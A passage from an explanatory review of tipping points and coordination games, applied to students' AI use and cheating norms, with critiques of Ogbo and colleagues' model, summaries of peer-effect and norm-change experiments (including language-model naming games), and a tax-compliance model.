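On a network, the effect of committed students depends on where they are as well as how many there are. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) reviews several studies of this question. On the ring with two neighbours each, one committed R student is enough to convert the rest at r = 1.8 if students choose best replies. In the groups of five, three committed students in the same group convert its other two members, because half of those members' contacts then play R. If the three are instead spread over distant groups,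 they convert nobody.

### When students have different thresholds

A committed R student has a threshold of zero because they choose R whatever the others do. In Granovetter's example, described earlier, everyone riots in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, but only one person riots in the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1.

A count of thresholds explains this. Let F(j) be the number of people whose threshold is j or lower. When j people are acting, more join if F(j) is larger than j, and the process stops if F(j) equals j. In the first crowd, F(j) is always j + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, F(1) is 1, so nobody joins the first rioter. Adding one committed rioter would restore the cascade, because two people would then be acting and those with threshold 2 would join them.

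Thresholds can also differ in the classroom game if students value reflection differently. A student with a personal reward rᵢ prefers R once a share 1 − rᵢ/3 of a large class plays it. Suppose everyone starts by playing O and then chooses best replies. If every student has a reward of 1.8, nobody switches. If rewards instead follow a normal distribution with an average of 1.8, R stops at about 9 per cent of the class when the standard deviation is 0.69, but reaches 99 per cent when it is 0.75, because slightly more students have rewards high enough to start the switch to R.

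The coordination game with identical students tips for a different reason. In that game, nobody wants to be among the first 40, so a change needs luck, a committed minority or a higher reward. One student more or less hardly alters the tipping share. Granovetter's crowd has no such barrier as long as the chain of thresholds is complete, and each person who joins has a reason to do so. The outcome depends on whether someone is ready to act at every stage, which cannot be determined from the average threshold.

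Chance also affects the two cases differently. In Granovetter's second crowd, one accidental act by anyone else is enough to start the full riot. If students sometimes act at random, a difference between two classes that depends on a single person will not last long. But random acts rarely produce the 40 or so simultaneous changes that a class of identical students needs.

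## A model of student AI use under reflective assessment

The classroom game comes from a larger model by Ogbo and colleagues, in which students choose among four ways of using AI. They built it to explain why university policies on AI often fail to change what students do, and when a reward for reflective work might succeed. They conclude that a small increase in the reward can shift a whole cohort to responsible use if it raises the reward past a threshold, and that rewards below the threshold achieve little.

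### Four ways of using AI

The model begins with two behaviours. Responsible use brings a learning benefit L at an effort cost C, and opportunistic use brings a short-term advantage S. A student whose partner behaves differently also incurs a legitimacy cost δ. In the notation of the general payoff matrix, a = L − C, b = L − C − δ, c = S − δ and d = S. Ogbo and colleagues set these payoffs to 1, 0, 1 and 2, so L − C = 1, S = 2 and δ = 1.

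They then add an assessment in which students explain and evaluate how AI contributed to their work. This gives four strategies:

- RR is responsible use with meaningful reflection, which earns a reward r and costs an effort κ.
- RS is responsible use with superficial reflection, which earns a fraction σ of the reward for the same fraction of the effort.
- O is opportunistic use without reflection, which the rules neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid.
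- M is clear misuse, which has the same payoffs as O minus a misconduct penalty τ.

RR is the behaviour called R in the classroom game. With κ = 1, σ = 0.4 and τ = 1, the published matrix becomes:

| | against RR or RS | against O | against M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RR earns** | r | r − 1 | −1 |
| **RS earns** | 0.6 + 0.4r | 0.4r − 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **O earns** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **M earns** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

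The cohort has 100 students, who copy one another by the Fermi rule with β = 0.1. Ogbo and colleagues assume that experimentation is rare and calculate the share of time the cohort spends under each norm from a Markov chain with four states, one for each strategy.

### Three results

The first result is the switch near r = 1.5. O prevails at low rewards and RR at high ones, while RS and M remain rare throughout. Solving the chain with the published payoffs gives these shares of time:

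| Reward r | RR | RS | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 1.5% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1.8 | 94% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

M's share never exceeds a few hundredths of a per cent at these rewards. RR's shares are within about two percentage points of those given by the two-norm formula, so the other two strategies have little effect here.

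Ogbo and colleagues then vary β, which they call "peer sensitivity". RR's share rises gradually with the reward at β = 0.01, more steeply at 0.1 and almost vertically at 0.5. They describe RR at β = 0.01 as "remaining marginal even at high incentive levels", but under their own payoffs the population spends about 37 per cent of its time at RR when r = 2 and 55 per cent when r = 3, more than at any other norm. Misuse is also no longer negligible, at about 14 per cent when r = 2, because students who copy almost at random often copy bad choices.

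The third result is a map of RR's share for different combinations of the reward r and the effort κ. O prevails where reflection takes a lot of effort for little reward, and RR prevails where the effort is low and the reward is high. A narrow diagonal band separates the two regions.

### Where the threshold comes from

Ogbo and colleagues find the threshold numerically, but risk dominance explains it. For any effort κ, RR earns 1 + r − κ against RR and r − κ against O, so it is risk-dominant over O when

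r − κ > 0.5

When κ = 1, this condition becomes r > 1.5, as in the classroom game. It also explains the diagonal band, because each extra unit of effort requires exactly one extra unit of reward. At β = 0.1, RR's share rises from 10 to 90 per cent as r − κ goes from about 0.27 to 0.72, whatever the effort.

In the model, only the difference between the reward and the effort matters, although Ogbo and colleagues interpret the map as showing that the reward should be proportionate to the effort. If a teacher makes the reflection twice as demanding, raising κ from 1 to 2, the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.5 rather than doubling to 3.

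Written with all the parameters, the condition is

r > κ + S − (L − C) − δ/2

A more capable chatbot could raise S, the advantage of the shortcut. If S rose from 2 to 3, the required reward would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. A task that taught students more would lower the required reward by the amount of the extra learning. The penalty τ does not affect the required reward because it applies only to M.

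### Why superficial reflection and misuse stay rare

Superficial reflection (RS) is risk-dominant over opportunism (O) when σ(r − κ) is above 0.5, which requires r > 2.25. But meaningful reflection (RR) earns (1 − σ)(r − κ) more than RS against every partner except M, so it is the better choice as soon as the reward exceeds the effort. RR therefore outperforms RS at rewards well below the level RS would need to displace O.

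RS still plays a small part in the transitions. At r = 1.5, RS accounts for about one in six successful takeovers of an all-O cohort, and an RS cohort usually moves on to RR. An RR cohort is about three times as likely to slip into superficial reflection as to go straight back to shortcuts, but it nearly always recovers from superficial reflection.

Ogbo and colleagues conclude from RS's low share that symbolic reflection cannot establish a responsible norm. This depends on their assumption that symbolic reflection earns 40 per cent of the reward for 40 per cent of the effort. If a student could instead have a chatbot write a plausible reflection, it might earn 70 per cent of the reward for 20 per cent of the effort. With κ = 1, RS would then be risk-dominant over O when r is above 1, and it would pay better than RR until r reaches about 2.67. Between those values, symbolic reflection would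 be the long-run norm. The teacher's ability to tell the two kinds of reflection apart may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

The rarity of misuse also follows from the payoffs. M always earns one unit less than O, because the model gives open rule-breaking a penalty and no additional advantage. In practice, a student who submits an entire chatbot-written essay presumably saves more time than one who takes a milder shortcut. Ogbo and colleagues take M's low share as a sign that universities should worry less about overt misconduct than about shortcuts that look acceptable. That may be true, but the model can't provide evidence for it, because it assumes that M always earns less than O.

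### The legitimacy cost is subtracted twice

The four-strategy matrix gives O a payoff of c − δ against a responsible student. Since c is already S − δ, the legitimacy cost δ is subtracted twice from O's payoff in a mismatch but only once from R's. The classroom game has the same difference, so its O students lose two units in a mismatch and its R students lose one.

If the cost were subtracted only once from O's payoff, O would get 1 against R instead of 0. RR would become an equilibrium at r = 1 and risk-dominant at r = 2. At r = 1.5, where the published model has its switch, an RR norm would hold less than 1 per cent of the time with β = 0.1.

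The condition for risk dominance would then be

r > κ + S − (L − C)

It no longer includes the legitimacy cost, because a student who thinks both types of partner are equally likely expects to lose δ/2 whichever behaviour they choose. Peer pressure therefore stabilises both norms without favouring either, but in the published version stronger peer pressure always helps responsible use.

Ogbo and colleagues describe δ as the cost of being out of step with peers, not as a cost that falls more heavily on one side, and they give no reason for subtracting it again for O. The value 1.5 depends on this second subtraction. One could defend the larger cost for O, because students who do the work may resent a free rider more than shortcut-takers resent someone who works hard.

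The paper's condition for a coordination game has a related problem. It requires a > b and d > c, which only means that a mismatch lowers a student's payoff. It should require a > c and d > b. In the two-strategy model, a and c are both 1, so a student who takes the shortcut among responsible classmates does as well as they do. Nothing in the payoffs sustains the R norm unless a reward for reflection exceeds the effort it takes or the legitimacy cost is subtracted from O's payoff a second time.

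There is a smaller error in the payoffs when RR or RS meets a student who misuses AI (M). The effort of reflection is deducted from their payoffs, but they receive no reward, although they do receive one when they meet O. Restoring the reward raises RR's share at r = 1.5 by only about one percentage point, because M is so rare.

### A steep curve is not a fast change

Ogbo and colleagues write that RR "rapidly" becomes dominant above the threshold and that strong peer sensitivity speeds up the change. Their graphs cannot show how fast behavior changes, because the horizontal axis is the reward and the vertical axis is a long-run share of time. A steep curve means that two cohorts with slightly different rewards would spend their time very differently in the long run, not that a cohort changes quickly when its teacher raises the reward.

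Greater sensitivity makes the change much slower. Based on the earlier waiting times for r = 1.5, an all-O cohort of 100 waits more than 10,000 times as long at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1, and even the shorter wait is longer than a three-year degree. For a cohort that already takes shortcuts, a reward just above 1.5 would probably have no effect before graduation unless something else moved many students to R at once.

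The term "peer sensitivity" may have contributed to this reading. Ogbo and colleagues associate a low β with students who use AI individually and take little notice of classmates. Under the Fermi rule, however, a low β means that students give little weight to classmates' payoffs, not that they ignore them. The pressure to match others comes from δ, which is the same in all three graphs.

Nor is a sudden switch evidence of coordination, as Ogbo and colleagues suggest, since the two-norm curve is just as steep without peer effects.

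### Rewards, penalties and missing data

Ogbo and colleagues present reflective assessment as an alternative to detection and punishment, but they do not compare the two. Between RR and O, the Fermi rule depends only on the difference in payoffs, so taking half a unit from every student who plays O would have the same effect as giving half a unit to every student who plays RR. The argument for rewards over punishment has to come from outside the model, perhaps because a teacher can mark a reflection but cannot reliably detect a shortcut.

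They suggest comparing rewards, penalties and mixtures of the two in future work. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) had already made such a comparison for firms that can commit in advance to adopting different technologies. Rewarding firms that kept their commitments produced more coordination than punishing those that broke them, at every budget in the study. That result may not carry over to students, who can't opt out of a compulsory assignment the way a firm in the model can avoid punishment by refusing to commit.

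They also propose extending the model to interactions in larger groups and on networks. A network alone might not move the threshold far, since the corrections in the previous section raise it by at most 0.125 when each student has four friends. Whether O incurs the legitimacy cost once or twice changes the threshold by four times as much.

The greatest need is for data, and Ogbo and colleagues call for surveys and behavioural experiments. The factors in their model are plausible, since *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) concludes from students' accounts that perceived risk, norms and effort still influence decisions to cheat. But Ogbo and colleagues chose the payoffs without measuring them. A reward of 1.5 cannot be converted into percentage points of a course grade until someone establishes how students weigh marks against effort and the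 opinion of classmates.

### Other models of student conduct

*Evolutionary Game Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Such as the Generative Pre-Trained Transformer* (2023) makes the school a player too. Schools supervise the use of AI actively or passively, and students take part actively or passively in learning to use it. Let x be the share of schools that supervise actively and y the share of students who take part. With the paper's starting values, the replicator equations become

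x' = x(1 − x)(y − 0.5)

y' = y(1 − y)(x − 0.6)

Schools do better by supervising actively when more than half of students take part, and students do better by taking part when more than 60 per cent of schools supervise. Both sides therefore end up active or both end up passive. Near the tipping point, a surplus on one side can offset an almost equal shortfall on the other. For example, if only 50 per cent of schools supervise, the system still moves towards full activity as long as slightly more than 60 per cent of students take part. In the classroom game, by contrast, the reward stays fixed whatever students do, so a department never gives up on them. As in Ogbo and colleagues' model, the supervision model's numbers do not come from data, and its equations leave out chance.

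*But everybody's doing it!* (Griebeler, 2019) models cheating in an exam. The moral cost of cheating falls as more classmates cheat, so widespread honesty and widespread cheating can each be an equilibrium. To choose between them, Griebeler uses *global games*, in which each person has slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs. That uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium, which in two-player games with two options is the risk-dominant one.

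This matters for the threshold near 1.5 because global games do not depend on copying or an unlimited run of experiments. If students have no established norm to follow and are unsure about the payoffs, risk dominance might predict their choices in a single assignment. Griebeler finds that better means of cheating and a greater dislike of effort make the cheating equilibrium more likely, much as a higher S or κ favours O. In Griebeler's model, the peer effect also weakens as classes grow, whereas in Ogbo and colleagues' model every student feels the same pressure whatever the class size.

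Some models of spreading misconduct have no tipping point. Abaali and Naji (2026), in *Impact of Punitive Sanctions on the Spread of Academic Fraud*, borrow from models of infectious disease and divide students into those who cheat, those who might and those who are unlikely to. Students move between these groups at rates that depend on exam conditions, sanctions and their own circumstances. Abaali and Naji say that more cheating students should raise some of these rates, but they hold the rates constant in their analysis. As a result, one student's cheating has no effect on anyone else, and the school always settles at the same mixture wherever it starts.

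In one example, about 60 per cent of students end up cheating. In another, where students switch away from cheating at a higher rate and towards it at a lower rate, about 1.5 per cent do. If the school then withdrew the measures that had changed these rates, cheating would return to its former level, but in a coordination game the new norm could survive. Observing what happens after a school withdraws an incentive would therefore help distinguish the two kinds of model.

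## Evidence from students and from tipping experiments

A class can have two stable norms only if its students respond strongly to what their classmates do. Even showing that they respond at all is difficult. Students who cheat often have classmates who cheat, but this may be because similar students chose the same college or because they all had an examiner who never checked. Each student also influences the group, so a correlation alone cannot show who influenced whom.

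### Cheating at military academies

Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, tried to get around these problems with data from the three main US military academies. They used anonymous questionnaires that Malmstrom had posted to more than 4,900 graduates of the classes of 1959 to 2002. Of the 2,060 who completed one, 17 per cent admitted to cheating at the academy and 53 per cent to cheating in high school. They defined each graduate's peers as the other respondents from the same academy and the same four-year group of classes.

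The method relies on high-school cheating having happened before students reached the academy, so nobody there could have caused it. If a cohort happens to include more high-school cheaters, and its students cheat more than students with the same high-school record in other cohorts, the group is probably influencing the individual. Applicants also have limited control over which academy they enter, because places depend partly on vacancies in their congressional district.

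Students were 2 to 3.4 percentage points more likely to cheat at the academy when the share of their peers who had cheated in high school was ten points higher. Carrell and colleagues then used the high-school figures to predict how many peers cheated at the academy, and estimated that a ten-point rise in peers' cheating there makes a student 6.1 to 7.5 points more likely to cheat. In both cases, the lower estimate comes from a model that also allows for changes over time at each academy.

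They think this influence works through what students tolerate. At the two academies with less cheating, students who suspected someone of cheating were more likely to report it. This fits a norm better than it fits the rival explanation, that cheating spreads because the authorities are too busy to catch everyone. However, the evidence is weak because it compares only three academies.

The data have other weaknesses. They come from graduates' own accounts, sometimes given decades later, and leave out expelled students. The earliest cohorts also show signs of sorting between academies, although the results were similar without them. The larger estimate, of 6.1 to 7.5 points, also depends on the assumption that peers' high-school habits matter only through their cheating at the academy.

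### A multiplier or two norms

Peer influence can be real and still be too weak to create two norms. Suppose one more student cheats for private reasons and this leads *a* others to cheat, on average. They in turn lead a² more to cheat, and so on. If a is below 1, the total is

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a)

This *social multiplier* is 2.57 with Carrell and colleagues' lowest estimate of a and 3.93 with their highest. They describe it as one cheater creating about three new ones, but the multiplier includes the first cheater, so the number of new ones is between about 1.6 and 2.9.

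A multiplier makes a class sensitive to incentives without making its behaviour depend on history. Suppose a large class in the classroom game follows the logit rule with β = 1. When the reward r is 1.5, half the class plays R. If the reward rises to 1.6, the direct effect raises R's share to 52.5 per cent, and the students' responses to one another raise it further, to about 60 per cent. When the reward returns to 1.5, R's share returns to half.

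Whether a class can have two stable norms depends on how students' thresholds are distributed, as in Granovetter's crowd. If x is the share of students following a norm and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, x stays constant where F(x) = x. *Modelling social norms* explains that there can be several such points. Two stable norms need a tipping share between them, where F crosses the line y = x from below. F is steeper than the line there, so each additional follower attracts more than one other. If the slope of F is below 1 everywhere, there is only one resting point. Under the logit rule, the slope in the classroom game is at most 0.75β, so two stable norms require β to be above 4/3.

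Carrell and colleagues' estimates are below 1, and so are the upper ends of their 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are about 0.83 and 0.88. But they fitted a straight line, and the true curve could be flat when cheating is rare or nearly universal and steeper than 1 in between. They also found that frequent high-school cheaters had a much stronger influence on students near the bottom of the class than on those near the top, so the average slope could be below 1 even if one group had its own tipping point. The study therefore supports peer influence but does not show whether the academies had two stable norms.

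### Conflict norms in 56 schools

Carrell and colleagues had to rely on differences in who was admitted. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) instead created the peer influence, in an experiment with 24,191 students at 56 schools in New Jersey. In randomly chosen schools, they encouraged a seed group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict such as bullying. The seed groups listed the conflicts at their own school, wrote slogans about them and put the slogans on posters, according to *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which adapts the programme.

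Paluck and colleagues based the experiment on the theory that people watch certain members of their community to learn what is normal. The results supported this theory, as the programme had a stronger effect when the seed group contained more "social referents", students who attract more of their schoolmates' attention. The US National Science Foundation reports that students exposed to these referents were more likely to express disapproval of conflict and to say that a friend had talked to them about reducing it.

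The effect on conflict itself is less certain. The original article reported a 30 per cent fall in disciplinary reports of conflict. In a 2018 correction, Paluck and colleagues lowered the figure to 25 per cent and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The experiment does not test for tipping either. A seed group made up about 5 to 7 per cent of an average school, and the main comparison was between schools with and without one. That comparison cannot show whether a group three times as large would have made behaviour improve suddenly or only in proportion to the group's size.

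### Norms that students misjudge

Students respond to what they think their classmates do and approve of, and they may be wrong about both. EGAP's *Brief 05*, on an earlier school study by Paluck and Shepherd, describes students who privately disapproved of harassment but did not defend its victims. Their schoolmates took this silence for acceptance.

The best-known student example is *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, their mean rating was about 5.3 for themselves and about 7 for the average student. In a follow-up over one term, men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they perceived, while women's did not. The misjudgement can therefore partly come true, though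 apparently not for everyone.

Such a mistake could change the outcome of the classroom game. At r = 1.8, R is the better choice for students who believe that at least 40 per cent of a large class plays it. If everyone underestimates R's share by 30 percentage points, R starts to spread only when its true share exceeds 70 per cent. A class in which 60 per cent do the work would then drift towards shortcuts, despite being well above the true tipping share of 40 per cent. Telling students the true figure would reverse the drift without changing the reward.

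KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* reports that many colleges, worried that warnings about binge drinking made it seem normal, began to publicise that most students drink moderately. Some public health officials say that reported heavy drinking then fell. Any such fall could have had other causes, and students who knew the message may have become less willing to admit to heavy drinking.

### AI use and what students believe about it

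The largest study of undergraduates' AI use covers more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities. Igor Chirikov and colleagues published it in *Science* in May 2026, using data from spring 2024. As Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley (2026) reports, about two thirds of the students had used generative AI, and almost 40 per cent used it at least monthly. At least 9 per cent of AI users had cheated with it. The share was 26 per cent among daily users and 7 per cent among monthly users. Chirikov notes that frequent use may lead to cheating, or that students inclined to cheat may use AI more.

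These figures are probably too low for today. Henricksen and Gallagher (2026) surveyed students at one university in spring 2026 for *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, and found that 84 per cent used AI at least once a week. The choice of university may explain part of the difference, but Chirikov also thinks that use has grown since 2024.

Rapid growth in AI use does not show that it has passed a tipping share. The tools have improved greatly, so a student might have started using them even if nobody else did. Under the replicator equation, a behaviour that is better regardless of what others do also spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. To show that classmates influence AI use, a study would have to separate their effect from that of the tools becoming more useful.

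Students report that peers play a modest role in their misuse of AI. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, about 30 per cent of participants named peer norms as a reason for using AI in ways they thought broke the rules. Some described AI use as normal in their cohort and felt pressure to conform or keep up. But 78 per cent named a heavy workload or overlapping deadlines, and about a third named unclear rules. People are not always aware of how much others influence them, so the 30 per cent figure may understate the influence of peers.

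Students' beliefs about one another's AI use are harder to interpret. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. Sixty per cent said they used AI tools, but 90 per cent believed that the average student did. The students may have overestimated their peers' use because they keep seeing chatbots on other people's screens, or they may have under-reported their own. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, some associated admitting to AI use with laziness or with being unable to do the work alone.

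Whether a department should publicise students' self-reported AI use depends on which explanation is right. If students overestimate how much their peers use AI, a department could weaken a false norm by publishing the true figure, as colleges tried to do with drinking. If they under-report their own use, the 90 per cent figure may be close to the truth, and announcing that four in ten students avoid AI would spread a falsehood that many students could recognise. Ling and colleagues suspect that under-reporting explains much of the gap. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found the same pattern for graded assignments and interpreted it the same way, although its sample was very small.

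At a liberal arts college, by contrast, students seemed to underestimate their peers' AI use. The 474 respondents in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) thought that 64.5 per cent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while more than 80 per cent reported using it themselves. But the second figure included occasional and non-academic use, so the two are not strictly comparable. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates of their peers' use. This could mean that beliefs influenced behaviour, or that students judged the whole college by their friends. Moreover, a student who uses AI is not necessarily taking a shortcut. None of these surveys measures what students believe about the share of their classmates who play O in the classroom game.

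### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of people who abandon a norm, which is hard to do in a real class. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random, showed both partners the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Each earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they did not. Participants saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large their group was.

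Every group soon agreed on a name. A committed minority of confederates then started using a different name and kept to it. The minority was below 25 per cent in five groups and 25 to 31 per cent in five others.

The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21 per cent of their groups, all failed. By the final round, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants in these groups were using the new name. In the groups with the five larger minorities, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

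Centola and colleagues had made their prediction in advance, assuming that people choose the name they have met most often in their recent interactions. They estimated from earlier experiments how many interactions people take into account. With a memory of 12 interactions, their simulations predicted a critical minority of 24.2 per cent. An older model, in which people choose among remembered names at random, had predicted about 10 per cent, and the failed minorities are evidence against it.

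The result is clear for such a small experiment, but ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. The groups played for only about 45 rounds on average, and under the model, the critical size over so short a time could be anywhere between 20 and 30 per cent.

### Why 25 per cent is not a universal constant

A short calculation shows where the prediction comes from. Let C be the share of committed people, and let x be the share of all choices that use the new name. Everyone else looks back at the last 12 names their partners used and picks the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Let q(x) be the chance that this is the new name. In a large group, x stays constant if

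x = C + (1 − C)q(x), or C = (x − q(x))/(1 − q(x))

As x rises from zero, the right-hand side of the second equation rises to a peak and then falls. When C is below the peak, the old name can persist alongside a few temporary converts. When C is above it, no stable state with the old name remains, and the group moves to the new one. The peak is 24.2 per cent, which agrees with the simulations.

Both names have the same payoff, so the tipping share is one half, and a committed minority would need half the group if everyone else chose exact best replies. A quarter can be enough because a memory of 12 is a small sample. Some people happen to meet committed members several times in a row, wrongly conclude that the new name is now more common, and adopt it, which makes others more likely to make the same mistake.

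Changing the assumptions moves the critical minority a long way:

| Memory | Payoffs | Critical minority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 interactions | equal | 11% |
| 12 interactions | equal | 24% |
| 100 interactions | equal | 39% |
| 12 interactions | new name pays twice as much | just under 10% |
| 12 interactions | old name pays twice as much | 43% |

In their supplement, Centola and colleagues report similar values for the first four cases. They describe the increase in the critical minority as marginal when people are biased towards the old convention. That may be true of a slight bias, but it isn't true of the twofold bias in the last row. They also found that when each person interacts with only ten others in a large random network, the critical minority falls slightly but stays above 20 per cent.

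They say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal. The names in their game were new to the participants and equally good, and nobody was attached to the old one. Students may have taken shortcuts for years, may enjoy the free time, and may expect classmates to object if they change. Each of these would raise the share needed to change the norm, while a reward for reflection would lower it. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, list theoretical predictions from 3 to 40 per cent.

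They also point out that most of this work studies conventions, not social norms in Bicchieri's narrower sense. Players in the naming game received a penalty for a mismatch but had no reason to disapprove of it.

### When nearly everyone prefers the other norm

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups with no planted members, where anyone could start a change. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 54 experimental societies, most with 20 members. In each round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, and it became the norm. Then, one at a time and at random times, the students' payoffs changed to favour green, until green was better for everyone. When paired students chose different colours, both paid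 a penalty, which was larger for the student whose colour was less common in the society.

If b is the extra payoff from one's preferred colour and p the maximum penalty, the tipping share for green is

x* = 0.5 − 0.5 b/p

Andreoni and colleagues set it at 43, 30 or 23 per cent by changing b or p. Under the replicator equation, an all-blue society would never leave blue in any of these cases, because a single person who chooses green always loses by it. Their model adds foresight. Some people accept a loss now because they expect their example to bring the change forward. If a person expects to hasten it by γ rounds, their personal threshold is

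0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

and they are willing to go first when this is zero or less.

The model assumes that γ varies from person to person, with a mean and a standard deviation of 1. At a tipping share of 30 per cent, about 31 per cent of people who prefer green would be willing to start. That proportion falls to about 9 per cent, or two people in a society of 20, at a tipping share of 35 per cent, and to practically nobody at 43 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore predicted that societies would change if the tipping share was below about 35 per cent and would otherwise remain stuck.

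They ran six societies under each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping share | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Students choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with public information on preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
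| Baseline in a smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with a reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions, which is the 96 per cent that Andreoni and colleagues report. That figure is slightly less impressive than it sounds because they first estimated the mean and spread of γ from the experiment, although the model also did well on data they had not used for the estimates. And because they set the tipping share at either 30 or 43 per cent, a cut-off of 38 per cent would have fitted those conditions as well as one of 35. The sharp difference between the results at 30 and 43 per cent is still strong evidence that the tipping share matters.

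In the baseline, the share of students choosing green never rose above 20 per cent, even when almost everyone would have been better off if all had switched. The students knew how preferences were changing, so they could not have been badly mistaken about what the others wanted, but each was waiting for enough others to switch first.

When students could choose the penalty, they raised it over time, even after most of them had come to prefer green. Those who had just lost money in a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. In the classroom, this would correspond to students who resent the shortcut norm but still make life unpleasant for anyone who breaks it, because everybody is worse off while a change is half finished.

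The last five conditions are the most useful for a teacher, because they left the payoff from each colour unchanged, apart from the reward for early movers. A poll or public information led to change in nine of twelve societies (ten, according to a later summary by Andreoni and colleagues). At the same tipping share, a society can therefore keep a norm or abandon it, depending on what its members expect of one another. The classroom game can't capture this effect, because its students respond only to current payoffs. Real students might respond to an anonymous poll showing that most of the class would rather do the work, if the teacher held it before shortcuts became a habit.

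Faster feedback did not help. Students in that condition learned sooner that nearly everyone was still choosing blue, and they tried to start a change less often than students in the baseline. Rewarding the first movers produced more of them in every society, but only half the societies changed, perhaps because the reward gave the next group of students no reason to follow. Most people who went first earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. They were more tolerant of risk than the others and disliked conforming more.

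Andreoni and colleagues also tested their model on the naming experiment and correctly predicted the outcome in all ten groups. But both experiments involved small groups that met briefly and played for modest sums. Andrighetto and Vriens caution that the same dynamics may not appear in large societies, and argue that longer experiments are needed to see how norms develop.

### The naming game among language models

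In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli replaced the human players with language models. In each population, copies of a single model met in random pairs, chose a name from a fixed list, received points for matching and remembered only their recent encounters. As theory and the human experiments had suggested, populations settled on a shared name without central coordination, and a large enough committed minority could then replace it.

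The populations also settled on some names far more often than others, even when a single copy of the model with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference between them. The size of the minority needed to change the established name varied widely between models. It also depended on whether the population tended to favour that name, much as a higher payoff for the old name raises the critical minority in the calculation above.

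## Uses outside education

Nothing in the coordination game is specific to students, and researchers have applied the same mathematics to taxpayers, firms, farmers and families. In several of these cases people clearly influence one another, but the payoffs do not make each behaviour the best choice when everyone else adopts it. The tipping results then need changes or do not hold.

### Tax compliance

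In the model by Meacci and colleagues, each taxpayer either pays or cheats. Both groups receive the same public services, so their payoffs differ only in costs. Each year, a cheater saves a year's tax, which counts as 1, but is fined F years' tax each time inspectors detect the cheating. If they detect each cheater d times a year on average, the average yearly payoff is 1 − Fd higher for cheating than for paying. Education can reduce this advantage by making people feel worse about cheating.

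The government spends a fixed share of its funds on enforcement. When more people cheat, revenue falls and inspectors catch fewer of them. This feedback alone does not cause hysteresis. Let c be the share of people who pay, λ the speed of imitation, μ the rate at which cheaters stop of their own accord, and D the detection rate when everyone pays. Detection then happens at the rate Dc. Without fines or education, the number of cheaters grows at a rate per cheater of

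λc − Dc − μ = (λ − D)c − μ

As payers become rarer, inspectors catch fewer cheaters, but fewer payers are left to copy the cheaters. Both effects are proportional to c, so inspectors only slow imitation. The growth rate changes sign at most once, and society has a single stable state.

Fines also make cheating less attractive to imitate, which changes the rate to

λc(1 − FDc) − Dc − μ

The effect of fines on imitation shrinks with the square of c, the share of the population that pays. If half the population stops paying, detection falls by half and the effect on imitation falls by three quarters. Deterrence can therefore collapse faster than recruitment, and the society can have two stable states. Education has a similar weakness if taxes pay for it. A budget fixed in absolute terms removes the hysteresis, because cheating can't reduce the budget.

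With a fine of 30 years' tax and no education, it takes 2.3 per cent of the common wealth to keep a compliant society compliant, but 3.6 per cent to restore compliance once it has collapsed. Between those budgets, either everyone pays or 69 to 85 per cent of people cheat. Recovery is also slow. In a version of the model where a few people start cheating spontaneously, it takes 274 years to bring cheating below 5 per cent with a budget 10 per cent above the level needed for recovery.

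Smaller fines avoid the trap. With the model's rates, hysteresis disappears when the fine is 1.25 years' tax or less, but maintaining compliance then takes 8.7 per cent of the common wealth, more than twice the rescue budget under the larger fine.

A fine of 30 years' tax is extreme, and the gap between the two budgets is much smaller when the fine is lower. With a fine of five years' tax, the budgets are 6.4 and 6.9 per cent. Meacci and colleagues took the rates from an earlier model, not from data on taxpayers. The result about police also depends on everyone paying the same amount of tax.

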